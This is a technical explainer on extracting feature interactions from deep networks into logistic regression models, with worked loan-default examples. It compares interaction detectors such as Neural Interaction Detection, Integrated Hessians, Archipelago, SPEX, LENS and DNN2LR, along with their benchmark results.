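# Distilling a Deep Network's Feature Interactions into a Logistic Regression: Fidelity, Losses and the Reliability of the Explanations

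## What does it mean to turn a deep network into a logistic regression with interaction terms?

Logistic regression is a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults or a patient has diabetes. It takes a list of facts about a case (the features), multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A deep neural network also computes a probability from features, but it uses several layers of simple computing units, and its output can depend on combinations of features that nobody specified in advance. Turning the network into a logistic regression means finding those combinations and writing them as interaction terms, each with its own weight. Here, "the network" means the trained deep model, and "the extracted model" means the readable model that an analyst builds from it.

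### Odds, logits and a small example

Logistic regression does its adding on the scale of odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 and a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. The natural logarithm of the odds is the logit. Because the logit can be any number at all, a weighted sum of features can never produce an impossible probability. The model is

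logit p = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

and the way back to a probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit p)). Each coefficient is the change in the log odds when its feature rises by one unit and the other features stay where they are. Analysts usually exponentiate it, as Levy and O’Malley (2020), in *Don’t dismiss logistic regression*, describe, to get an odds ratio: the factor that multiplies the odds.

An invented model of loan default predicts the probability of default, p, from two features coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Feature a is a missed payment in the past year, and b is a recent fall in income. The model is logit p = −3 + 2a + b. The right-hand columns of the table show the same model with an interaction term, 1.5ab, added.

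| a | b | logit | probability | logit with 1.5ab | probability with 1.5ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.047 | −3 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.269 | −1 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.119 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.5 | 0.818 |

In the simpler model, a missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e², about 7.4, whether or not income has fallen. It raises the probability of default by 0.22 if income has not fallen and by 0.38 if it has, but on the logit scale the effects of the missed payment and the fall in income are added together.

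The product ab equals 1 only when both features are present, so the new term changes the prediction only for that group, raising it from 0.500 to 0.818. Its coefficient is the extra log odds for having both features, beyond what each contributes alone. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, pass on a suggestion by Jaccard and colleagues (2003) to regroup such a formula so that the slope of a depends on b. Here that gives (2 + 1.5b)a + b − 3. The odds ratio for a missed payment is still 7.4 when income has held up, but it is about 33 when income has fallen, larger by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. The coefficient 2, which described the effect of a for everybody before the product was added, now describes it only for people without b.

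With many features the general form is

logit p = b₀ + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

where the second sum runs over whichever pairs the analyst includes. Categorical features fit the same scheme through cross features: "female and teacher", for instance, is an input that equals 1 for women who teach and 0 for everyone else. A generalized additive model loosens the formula further. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, write it as an intercept plus a learned curve for each feature plus a learned function for each chosen group of features. Logistic regression is the special case in which the total is a logit, every curve is a straight line and every group function is a product.

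### What counts as an interaction, and how a network makes one

A product is only one kind of interaction. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, use a definition that does not depend on any particular formula. A set of features I interacts in a function f if it is impossible to write

f(x) = Σ fᵢ(x without xᵢ), summing over the features i in I,

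that is, as a sum of functions each of which ignores at least one member of the set. For two features this means that f does not split into one part that ignores the first and another part that ignores the second. The function sin(x₁ + x₂) has an interaction although it contains no product. In x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄) there is a pairwise interaction between features 1 and 2 and a three-way interaction among 2, 3 and 4. Every three-way interaction also brings with it the pairwise interactions among its members.

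With two yes/no features, the test takes the logit for "both", subtracts the logits for "a only" and "b only", and adds the logit for "neither". Any sum g(a) + h(b) gives zero, because each value of g and h is added once and subtracted once. The simpler loan model gives 0 + 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. The larger one gives 1.5 + 1 + 2 − 3 = 1.5, which is the coefficient of the product term.

A network can produce the same 1.5 interaction without receiving a product as input. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 when a and b are both 1 and 0 otherwise, so it equals ab. If the output layer multiplies this unit by 1.5 and adds it to −3 + 2a + b, the network computes the larger loan model. Without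 the activation function, the unit would output the sum a + b − 1, and the network would have no interaction between a and b.

Tsang, Cheng and Liu prove that features can interact in a standard feedforward network only if they all feed, directly or through earlier layers, into some common hidden unit. Features that never share a hidden unit are combined only in the final sum, which creates no interaction. Sharing a unit doesn't guarantee an interaction, because later layers can cancel what earlier ones created. For example, max(0, u) − max(0, −u) equals u, however many features are summed in u. Tsang, Cheng and Liu consider such exact cancellation very unlikely in a trained network.

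With numerical features, the coefficient of a product term depends on the range of the inputs as well as on the network, a complication that doesn't show up with yes/no features. The unit max(0, x₁ + x₂) is flat on one side of a line and slopes on the other, and no product reproduces it exactly. Tsang and colleagues derive the best quadratic approximation to this kind of unit when both inputs range from −1 to 1. For max(0, x₁ + x₂), their formula gives x₁x₂ a coefficient of 0.6. If the inputs range from −2 to 2 instead, the coefficient halves, although the unit has not changed.

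### Too many pairs to try

An analyst could search for interactions directly in the data, without the network, but there are often too many candidates to search easily. Among p features there are p(p − 1)/2 pairs. *DNN2LR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives counts of 45 pairs for 10 features, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. The number of triples grows faster, reaching 161,700 for 100 features. A single pair may also need many coefficients. *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (Havrylenko and Heger, 2022) shows that an interaction between two categorical features with R and S categories needs (R − 1)(S − 1) coefficients, which is 171 for features with 20 and 10 categories.

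Testing every pair is slow because even one model takes a long time to refit on a large insurance data set. It also produces false positives. If none of the 4,950 pairs truly interacted and an analyst tested each at the usual 5 percent level, about 250 would still look significant. The lasso, a penalty that shrinks unhelpful coefficients to zero, avoids separate tests, but the analyst must first list every candidate term and can find only interactions of the forms listed. Havrylenko and Heger report that actuaries often rely on expert judgement and inspect plots of the pairs they already suspect.

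A network doesn't need such a list. It trains on the plain features, and training adjusts the weights of all its hidden units together to improve prediction. The fitted function already contains whatever feature combinations proved useful. Examining that one function for interactions often takes much less computation than testing thousands of separate models.

### Why not keep the network?

Lenders, insurers and doctors have reasons to want a readable model. In the United States, the official commentary on credit denial rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires the reasons a lender gives an applicant to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applied this requirement to "black-box" models too, and warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate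 a model, so lenders must be able to check the approximation. A lender that decides with a short logistic regression can take its reasons from the formula it used.

Insurers also have a commercial motive. They price policies with generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, and Havrylenko and Heger point out that insurers do not want sudden large changes in their tariffs. Adding a missing interaction to an existing formula therefore suits them better than replacing it. In medicine, Levy and O'Malley call logistic regression the most widely used model for binary outcomes and argue that clinicians will not widely adopt models they cannot interpret.

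### Three places a coefficient can come from

Once the analyst has decided to include the interaction term ab, they need a way to set its coefficient. The published methods use similar vocabulary but set it in different ways.

To get a **refitted coefficient**, the analyst takes only a list of promising feature combinations from the network, adds them to a logistic regression and fits every coefficient to the original labels. Liu and colleagues' DNN2LR and Havrylenko and Heger's insurance procedure both work this way. Levy and O'Malley use a random forest, an average of many decision trees, instead of a network. Jia and colleagues recently took the list from TabPFN, a large network pretrained on synthetic tables, and then fitted a generalized additive model to the actual data set. Given the chosen terms, the refitted coefficients are the weights that best predict the observed outcomes.

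An **imitated coefficient** comes from the network's outputs. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) discards the labels, runs the cases through the network, records its logits and fits an additive model that minimizes the average squared difference from them. This is distillation, in which the network is the "teacher" and the simpler model the "student". The coefficient describes the network's outputs over the cases used for the fit, whether or not those outputs are correct. Some methods use both the labels and the network's outputs. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) fits a separate sparse linear model to the labels for each test case, while pulling the prediction for that case towards the teacher's.

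A **translated coefficient** is calculated from the network's weights, without any fitting. *NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) replaces each activation function g with a Taylor polynomial, a sum of powers that matches the function closely near one point, and then multiplies everything out layer by layer. For a unit with input u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the expansion up to the square is g(0) + g′(0)u + ½g″(0)u². Multiplying out u² produces the term g″(0)w₁w₂x₁x₂, so the interaction coefficient is g″(0)w₁w₂. The coefficient describes what the weights compute as long as u stays near zero. *nn2poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2024) states that the approximation therefore needs constraints on the weights during training, so the method does not suit every network that is already trained.

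These numbers can differ considerably, as the loan example shows. Suppose the network gives borrowers with both features a default probability of 0.818, while in the data only 70 percent of them default, and the network and data agree on the other three groups. Refitting gives ab a coefficient of 0.85, the logit of 0.70. Imitation gives 1.5, as does translation, approximately, if the Taylor approximation is good. None of these values is a mistake, but readers will be misled if they take 0.85 as a description of the network or 1.5 as a description of borrowers.

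### Agreeing with the network and being right

The same example shows the difference between fidelity and accuracy. Fidelity is how closely the extracted model's outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs, and accuracy is how well a model predicts the true labels. The model that imitates the network has perfect fidelity here, so it repeats the network's error about borrowers with both features. The refitted model has lower fidelity but predicts better. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, notes that a faithful copy may reproduce its target's errors and spurious relationships, so fidelity and accuracy need separate tests.

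A linear copy's fidelity to a network can also differ from its accuracy in real data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to its outputs. This linear copy accounted for 92 percent of the variation (R²) in the network's predictions but only 67 percent of the variation in the true costs. The network accounted for 87 percent of the variation in the true costs, and an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data accounted for 78 percent. An analyst who wanted a good linear predictor would therefore have done better to fit it directly to the data. In a second experiment, on California house prices, fidelity was about 0.65 both in the middle of the income range and at the top, but the copy predicted worse than the network in the middle and better at the top.

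Whether accuracy or fidelity matters more depends on what the extracted model is for. If it will replace the network, accuracy comes first. *When stakes are high* (2020), for example, replaces a black box with a generalized linear model for insurance pricing, though it also checks fidelity and interpretability. If the network still makes the decisions and the extracted model only explains them, low fidelity makes the explanation worthless, even if the extracted model predicts well.

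High fidelity is not enough to show why the network behaves as it does. Suppose that every borrower in the data whose income has fallen (b = 1) has also missed a payment (a = 1). Then ab always equals b in the data, and the formulas −3 + 2a + b + 1.5ab and −3 + 2a + 2.5b give identical outputs. Both match the network perfectly on these borrowers, but only the first contains the interaction that the network computes. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to examine the network's weights or test it on a borrower with a fallen income and no missed payment, a combination missing from the data.

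## How can one tell which features a network has combined?

An interaction detector scores or ranks the feature combinations a trained model has learned. Some detectors use the network's weights, some take derivatives of its output, and others change its inputs and record how the output changes. These methods can give different results for the same network because they make different errors and measure slightly different things.

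### Reading the weights

Tsang and colleagues published Neural Interaction Detection in 2017. It starts from their result that features can interact only if they feed into a common hidden unit. On its own this rule excludes almost nothing, because nearly every weight in a trained network differs at least slightly from zero, so every feature reaches every unit. The method therefore measures how strongly two features share each unit in the first hidden layer:

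score(i, j) = Σ zᵣ × min(|wᵣᵢ|, |wᵣⱼ|), summing over the first-layer units r.

Here wᵣᵢ is the weight from feature i to unit r, and zᵣ is a measure of how much unit r can affect the output. Consider an invented network with three features and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.1x₃)

h₂ = max(0, 0.2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃)

output = 1.5h₁ − 2h₂

With only one hidden layer, z is the absolute value of the unit's outgoing weight, so it is 1.5 for h₁ and 2 for h₂.

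| Pair | Share from h₁ | Share from h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.40 | 2.65 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 | 2 × 1 = 2.00 | 2.15 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.40 | 0.55 |

The pair x₁ and x₂ ranks first because both features have large weights into h₁. The pair x₁ and x₃ ranks last because the two features never have large weights into the same unit, although each has a large weight into some unit.

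The formula takes the smaller weight because a unit that receives one feature with weight 3 and another with weight 0.01 barely combines them. The arithmetic mean of those weights, about 1.5, would suggest a strong interaction. Tsang and colleagues wanted a measure that is zero when either weight is zero, never falls when a weight grows, and responds less to changes in the larger weights. These requirements ruled out the maximum and the arithmetic mean but left the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum. In trials on artificial data, the minimum recovered the largest number of true interactions before the first false one.

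The quadratic approximation to a ReLU unit described earlier also supports this choice. If m is the smaller absolute weight and M the larger, and both inputs range from −1 to 1, the product term has a coefficient of size

¾ × (1 − m²/(5M²)) × m.

The factor in front of the final m lies between 0.6 and 0.75, so the coefficient is nearly proportional to the smaller weight. If both weights are 1, tripling one raises the coefficient only from 0.6 to 0.73, while tripling both raises it to 1.8.

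In a deeper network, a unit can affect the output by many routes. To get z, the method multiplies the absolute weights along each route and adds up the results. The justification is that z is a Lipschitz bound, meaning that a change in the unit's value can change the network's output by at most z times as much. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to the unit is a sum over routes, where each route contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of the activation functions along it. A ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, so no route can contribute more than the product of its absolute weights.

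Because z is an upper limit, the score can be too high. In the earlier example of two units that cancel, max(0, u) − max(0, −u) with u = x₁ + x₂, each unit adds 1 to the score although there is no interaction. The score also leaves out the constants inside the units. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 10) is a sum, because the unit never switches off. It still gets the same score as max(0, x₁ + x₂), which does contain an interaction.

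The score can also be too low, because it assumes that interactions form in the first hidden layer. Suppose one first-layer unit passes on x₁, another passes on x₂, and a second-layer unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). As before, this equals x₁x₂ for yes/no features, but neither first-layer unit receives both features, so the pair's score is zero. Tsang and colleagues accepted this assumption because it makes the method fast and the method did well in their tests.

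The method can also use the same weights to find candidate interactions of more than two features. At each unit, it sorts the features by absolute weight and considers the top two, the top three and so on, which yields at most p − 1 candidates per unit for p features. It can wrongly identify several linked pairs, as in x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, as one three-way interaction. The score has no sign for interactions of any order, so it can help an analyst choose terms for a logistic regression but cannot supply their coefficients.

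### A test on ten known functions

Tsang and colleagues tested the method on data from ten formulas, F1 to F10, which contain interactions of various shapes and orders among ten features. For each formula they generated 30,000 cases, trained networks with four hidden layers on a third of them, and scored every pair of features. They used both an ordinary network and a design that added a small separate network for each feature, intended to learn the main effects and leave the interactions to the main network. In both, a penalty on large weights suppressed unimportant connections.

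They measured success by AUC, here the chance that a pair of features that interacts in the formula scores higher than a pair that does not. The comparison included Additive Groves, a 2008 method that fits ensembles of regression trees with and without each interaction, and two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), a classical significance test. It also included RuleFit, which measures interactions in a model built from decision rules, and the hierarchical lasso, which selects product terms in a linear model.

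| Method | Mean AUC over ten functions | AUC on F6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Interaction Detection, ordinary network | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Neural Interaction Detection, separate main effects | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Additive Groves | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| RuleFit | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| ANOVA | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Hierarchical lasso | 0.70 | 0.73 |

These were strong results for 2017, and Neural Interaction Detection ran orders of magnitude faster than Additive Groves. The two network designs had equal averages, but the one with small single-feature networks did much worse on F6. That formula contains the square root of x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀², a three-way interaction that looks much like the sum of three separate parabolas. The single-feature networks learned the parabolas as main effects, which left the main network little of the interaction to learn. The ordinary network did worse on F2 and F4, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.85,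 compared with 0.85 and 0.996 for the other design. It built main effects out of units shared with other features, which created false interactions.

In the F6 failure, the detector gave low scores to the pairs among x₈, x₉ and x₁₀, which counts as an error because they interact in the formula. But if the network had replaced the interaction with three parabolas, the low scores described the network accurately. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) deals with this difficulty by first applying the explanation methods in its synthetic experiments to the true function, where any error must come from the method. It then applies them to models fitted to noisy data, where errors can also come from the model, including interactions that are absent from the true function.

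The benchmark also labels pairs as "true" even when their interaction is negligible. In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) calculated the strength of each "true" pair in later versions of the ten functions. Of 104 such pairs, 40 had an interaction smaller than 2 percent of the function's standard deviation. Of these, 38 came from splitting a larger interaction into pairs. The other two did not interact over the range of inputs in the test, just as x and y do not interact in |x + y| when neither is negative, because it then equals x + y. A detector that ranks these pairs low gets a worse score, even though it has missed almost nothing.

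### Taking derivatives

The mixed second derivative measures interaction more directly. In the earlier loan model, the slope with respect to a is 2 + 1.5b, and that slope changes with b at a rate of 1.5, the interaction coefficient. For two features that don't interact, this derivative is zero everywhere. According to the survey by Tsang and colleagues, researchers were using it to extract interactions from logit models by 2003 and from small neural networks with smooth activation functions by 2006. Liu and colleagues' DNN2LR relies on a related sign of interaction, which is how much a feature's influence varies from case to case.

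The approach fails for ReLU networks. A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces joined at kinks. On each piece the slopes are constant, so all second derivatives are zero, and at the kinks they do not exist. For example, the unit max(0, a + b − 1) creates an interaction between a and b only through its kink, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, solve this by replacing each ReLU in the trained network with softplus, a smooth curve that stays close to it:

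softplus(u) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βu)).

The larger β is, the closer the curve lies to the ReLU. At β = 10 the two never differ by more than about 0.07. The replacement needs no retraining, and it spreads each kink over an interval in which the second derivative is positive, but only a short one. For a single unit at β = 10, the second derivative is 2.5 at the old kink but less than 0.001 at a distance of 1. A detector that measures the second derivative only at the case being explained will therefore usually get a value close to zero.

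Janizek and colleagues' method, Integrated Hessians, adds up the derivatives along a path instead. (The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives.) It extends a method called Integrated Gradients, which starts from a baseline input x′, such as all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual case x. Along the way it adds up the slope with respect to each feature and multiplies the total by the change in that feature. The results, one per feature, sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′). Integrated Hessians applies the same procedure to those results, to find how much of feature i's contribution depends on feature j. For two different features this gives

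Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) ∫∫ αβ × fᵢⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ,

where fᵢⱼ is the mixed second derivative and α and β run from 0 to 1. (This β has nothing to do with the one in softplus.) All the Γ values together, including one for each feature with itself, again sum to f(x) − f(x′).

Janizek and colleagues illustrate the benefit of Integrated Hessians with a network whose output is high when exactly one of two yes/no features is on. The output is flat around all four possible inputs, so the second derivatives there are zero. The path from neither feature being on to both being on crosses the region where the output rises and falls, so Integrated Hessians correctly finds a negative interaction.

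Its interaction values can understate a product's coefficient, though, as the loan example shows. For a borrower with both features and a baseline with neither, the product 1.5ab contributes 1.5 to the logit. The formula assigns 0.375 each to a with b and b with a, and the remaining 0.75 to the terms for each feature with itself, which Janizek and colleagues call main effects. An analyst who read the pair's total, 0.75, as the coefficient of ab would get half the true value of 1.5.

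The result also depends on inputs that cannot occur. The network 1.5 × max(0, a + b − 1) agrees with 1.5ab for all four kinds of borrower but differs from it at points on the path such as a = b = 0.5. Γ is 0.375 for 1.5ab, but about 0.26 for the ReLU network when a very sharp softplus replaces the ReLU.

### Switching features on and off

A detector can avoid both derivatives and impossible halfway values by comparing four outputs of the network:

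f(i and j) − f(i) − f(j) + f(none).

In the first term, both features have their actual values. In each of the next two, only one does, and in the last, both are "off", or at their baseline values. This extends the loan example's test for yes/no features to features of any kind. It gives 1.5 for both versions of the loan network. It works on ReLU networks and needs only the network's outputs, not its weights.

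The detector must also set the other features to some value when it makes this comparison, and the result can depend on those values. If a network computes the product abc, the difference for a and b is 1 when c is on and 0 when c is off. With n features, each pair has 2ⁿ⁻² such settings, which is too many to try when n is large.

Two indices from game theory combine these differences into one number. The Banzhaf interaction index is the plain average of the difference over all settings of the other features. The Shapley interaction index first averages over the settings with the same number of features switched on, then averages the results. For a and b in the product abc, both indices equal 1/2. For any pair in a product of four features, the Banzhaf index is 1/4 and the Shapley index is 1/3. With five features, they are 1/8 and 1/4. A network that computes such a product has no pairwise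 term when written as a formula in on/off features. A positive index for a pair can therefore be a share of a larger interaction, and an analyst who adds only the pairwise product to a logistic regression will not reproduce that larger interaction.

Computing the indices exactly for n features takes up to 2ⁿ outputs, which is more than a million for 20 features. Sampling reduces this number, but the computation can still take too long. Janizek and colleagues estimated that even a rough sampled version of the Shapley index would need about 1,000 hours to score all pairs of 500 features in 1,000 cases.

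*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) proposes a shortcut called Archipelago, which sets the other features either all to their actual values or all to the baseline. In each setting, the method calculates the four-point difference, divides it by the sizes of the two features' changes and squares the result. It then averages the two squares. With 40 features, scoring every pair takes about 1,600 network outputs. The shortcut assumes that no interaction of more than three features requires a mixture of actual and baseline values. This is plausible for text when the baseline is a blank, because a blank has no meaning that could combine with other words.

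In a synthetic test, Archipelago's detector ranked the pairs perfectly on all four functions. Neural Interaction Detection, ANOVA and the two Shapley-type indices had AUCs close to 0.5 on three of them, where the interactions were conditions such as "these 20 features all have their target values". Tsang and colleagues built the functions around the two settings that Archipelago examines, so the test shows that the shortcut works when its assumption holds, but gives little evidence of how often it holds.

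### Finding interactions among hundreds of inputs

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid the 2ⁿ problem differently. They assume that only a few interactions matter, so their method can look for interactions of any order without listing the candidates. They designed it for language models, where the features are the words or sentences of a text and switching one off means masking it.

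SPEX describes the network's response to masking as a Fourier expansion, which for on/off features is a sum with one term for every possible group of features. Each term equals plus or minus a fixed coefficient, depending on whether an odd or even number of features in the group are on. With two features, the pair's coefficient is a quarter of the four-point difference, or 0.375 in the loan example. With more features, it is a quarter of the pair's Banzhaf index.

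SPEX begins its search for the large coefficients with a small, structured set of masks, typically 256. A Fourier transform of the network's outputs on these masks gives 256 numbers, each the sum of many coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most of these sums contain at most one large coefficient.

To work out which group of features a large coefficient belongs to, the method repeats the measurement several times, each time with a chosen set of features flipped in every mask. A flip leaves the size of each coefficient unchanged, but reverses its sign if the flipped set includes an odd number of the group's features. For the group of features 2 and 5, flipping feature 2 alone reverses the sign, while flipping both does not. Over enough repeats, the pattern of signs identifies the group. Kang and colleagues choose the flips from an error-correcting code, so that the method can identify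 the group even if other coefficients in the sum have corrupted some of the signs. SPEX subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other sums that contain it, which can expose more coefficients, and repeats the search.

At this setting the method needs 21,504 masked inputs for texts of 12 to 36 words and 43,008 for texts of about 1,000 to 2,000 words, while the number of possible groups rises from thousands to a number with hundreds of digits. Kang and colleagues tested how well the recovered expansion predicted the network's output on 10,000 new random masks of the same text. For movie reviews, it explained 97 percent of the variation at 16 to 31 words, 82 percent at 128 to 255 words and 71 percent above 1,000 words. LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model without interactions, explained 75, 63 and 59 percent at the same lengths.

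SPEX had no clear advantage on short texts over methods that list every candidate interaction. For question-answering inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, it explained 67 percent of the variation, while a least-squares fit with all interactions of up to three sentences explained 72 percent. SPEX is useful mainly when there are too many candidates to list. It can fail if the network's interactions are not sparse, and computing tens of thousands of outputs for one explanation takes a lot of computation. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up, aims to reduce the number of calls to the model.

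SPEX can also be used on tabular models, since its coefficients convert directly into the other indices. Jia and colleagues applied it to the TabPFN network on 79 small data sets and compared how well the different indices picked interaction terms for generalized additive models. For regression, the best was Faith-Banzhaf, which uses the coefficients of the limited-order formula that best fits the network's outputs on masked inputs. Its average rank among nine methods was 3.5, against 4.3 for the plain Banzhaf index and 4.6 for the raw Fourier coefficients. For classification, the choice among the Shapley and Banzhaf types hardly mattered, since their average ranks were all between 2.9 and 3.2.

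### What "off" means

The results of Archipelago and SPEX, like the Shapley and Banzhaf indices, depend on what it means to switch a feature off, and Integrated Hessians similarly depends on its baseline. For example, consider the unit max(0, x₁ + x₂) at x₁ = x₂ = 1. If "off" means 0, the four-point difference is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, which suggests that there is no interaction. If "off" means −1, it is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because only the second includes points on both sides of the kink.

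The sign can change as well. The loan model gives a difference of 1.5 for a borrower with both features and a baseline with neither. It gives −1.5 for a borrower with a missed payment and steady income, compared with a baseline borrower who has no missed payment but a fallen income. The model and its coefficient of 1.5 for ab are the same in both calculations. The sign flips because switching income "off" in the second calculation means introducing the fall in income.

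For tables, an analyst can replace hidden values with zeros, averages or the values of another real case. For text, Archipelago's tests replaced words with an underscore, while SPEX's tests used a token for an unknown word. For images, Archipelago's tests replaced hidden regions with zeros, while SPEX's tests blurred the hidden patches. Many of the resulting inputs look nothing like the network's training data, so a detector may measure how the network handles strange inputs more than how it handles normal ones.

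Averaging over many baselines makes the result depend less on any one. Janizek and colleagues draw several baselines from the training data. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) calculates the four-point difference for many pairs of inputs and reference values and averages the absolute results. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative interactions from cancelling, but it also discards the sign and makes any irregularity in the network add to the score.

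Gao and Sun's method, LENS, averages in the opposite order. It sets a pair of features to each combination in a grid of values, leaves the other features as they are in real cases, and records the network's average output in a table. It then subtracts the row mean and the column mean from every cell and adds back the overall mean. The remainder is zero everywhere if the two features don't interact in the averaged output. For two yes/no features with equal weights, every cell of the remainder has a quarter of the magnitude of the four-point difference. Because LENS averages before it measures the interaction, it can miss one that is positive in one group of cases and negative in another.

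### Recent comparisons

Gao and Sun also ran one of the newest comparisons of detectors, in November 2026. They used twelve functions with known interactions, including F1 to F10, with 32 repetitions and 10,000 cases each. They scored each method by the share of true pairs it placed in its top 15.

| Detector | Works from | Share of true pairs in top 15 |
|---|---|---|
| LENS | Outputs | 0.95 |
| Integrated Hessians | Derivatives | 0.94 |
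| Archipelago | Outputs | 0.77 |
| SHAP-IQ (sampled Shapley-type index) | Outputs | 0.72 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | Weights | 0.67 |
| Faith-Shap (fitted Shapley-type index) | Outputs | 0.56 |

LENS, Integrated Hessians and Neural Interaction Detection were all run on the same softplus networks, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.67 is good evidence that the weight-based score loses information. Part of the gap may come from training, since Tsang and colleagues relied on a penalty that removes unimportant connections. The figures for Archipelago and the Shapley-type methods come from reference implementations and are less directly comparable. LENS is Gao and Sun's own method, but it scores almost the same as Integrated Hessians, which other researchers developed.

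How a detector scales its scores can matter as much as what it examines. Friedman's H², a popular statistic, divides the strength of an interaction by the total variation that the two features produce together. Gao and Sun give the example of a model that has learned 10x₁ + x₁x₂ plus a tiny spurious term in x₃x₄, with every feature equal to 1 or −1. H² is only about 0.01 for the real interaction, because the main effect of x₁ accounts for most of the variation that x₁ and x₂ produce. H² is 1 for the spurious pair, however small the term, because x₃ and x₄ have no other effect. On boosted tree models, dropping the division raised the share of true pairs in the top 15 from 0.48 to 0.88.

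A ranking also doesn't determine how many pairs to keep, since a fitted model has at least a faint interaction between almost any two features. To set a cutoff, LENS trains a second model of the same kind on separate data. It keeps a pair only if the second model reproduces enough of the pair's interaction pattern and the reproduced part exceeds 2 percent of the spread of the predictions. On data without interactions, LENS with boosted trees wrongly reported a pair in 7 of 120 runs. When Gao and Sun kept the size threshold but removed the second model, they got about three false pairs in every run on their largest such data sets. On French motor insurance data, some of the first model's strongest interactions were also largely absent from the second.

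Correlated features remain difficult. Gao and Sun generated data in which only x₀ and x₁ interacted, then added a noisy copy of each, with a correlation of 0.9. With boosted trees, LENS reported the true pair and two pairs involving copies in 19 of 20 runs. With neural networks, it reported only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. The extra pairs were not real interactions in the data, but the tree models had used the copies, and did so again on fresh data, so the longer list described those models correctly.

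## How does the DNN2LR method build a logistic regression from a network?

Liu and colleagues designed DNN2LR in 2020 for tables with dozens or hundreds of columns, such as loan applications. The method trains a network, uses it to shortlist feature combinations, and then fits a logistic regression that includes those combinations to the original labels. The network therefore influences the final coefficients only through the shortlist.

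### Scoring how much a contribution varies

Liu and colleagues call each column of the table a field, so "occupation" is a field and "teacher" is one of its values. Their network gives every value an embedding, a list of ten numbers that training adjusts along with the other weights. The embeddings pass through two hidden layers of ReLU units, and a final sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability.

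After training, the analyst runs a separate set of validation cases through the network. For each value in each case, the analyst finds the slope of the output with respect to each number in the embedding, multiplies the slope by that number and adds up the ten products:

contribution = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀

The embedding of "teacher" is the same for every teacher, but the slopes can differ, because the rest of the case affects which hidden units are active. Liu and colleagues average the contribution over all teachers and define the "interpretation inconsistency" of the value in one case as

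inconsistency = (contribution in this case − average contribution of the same value)².

In the loan model with the 1.5ab term, if the embedding is the single number 1, a missed payment contributes 2 to the logit of a borrower with steady income and 3.5 to the logit of a borrower whose income has fallen. If the two groups are the same size, the average contribution is 2.75 and every borrower's inconsistency is 0.75², or about 0.56. Without the interaction term, the contribution is always 2 and the inconsistency is 0.

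The score also depends on how common each case is. If only one in ten borrowers with a missed payment has lost income, the average contribution falls to 2.15. The inconsistency is then 1.82 for the borrowers who lost income and 0.02 for the others, although the model has not changed.

Comparing slopes between cases works on ReLU networks, where second derivatives fail, because the output's slope differs between two cases on opposite sides of a kink. But the comparison fails when the output is flat around all the actual cases, as in Janizek and colleagues' example with two yes/no features. Every contribution is then zero, and so is the inconsistency, even though the features interact strongly.

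### From scores to a shortlist

The scores form a table with a row for each validation case and a column for each field. DNN2LR flags the highest 5 percent of entries in the whole table. For every combination of two, three or four fields, it then counts the cases in which it flagged all of them. With N fields, it keeps the 3N most frequent combinations as candidates. Liu and colleagues used 5N for a data set with only nine fields and found that 2N was often enough. For 100 fields, 3N leaves 300 candidates out of 4,087,875 possible combinations.

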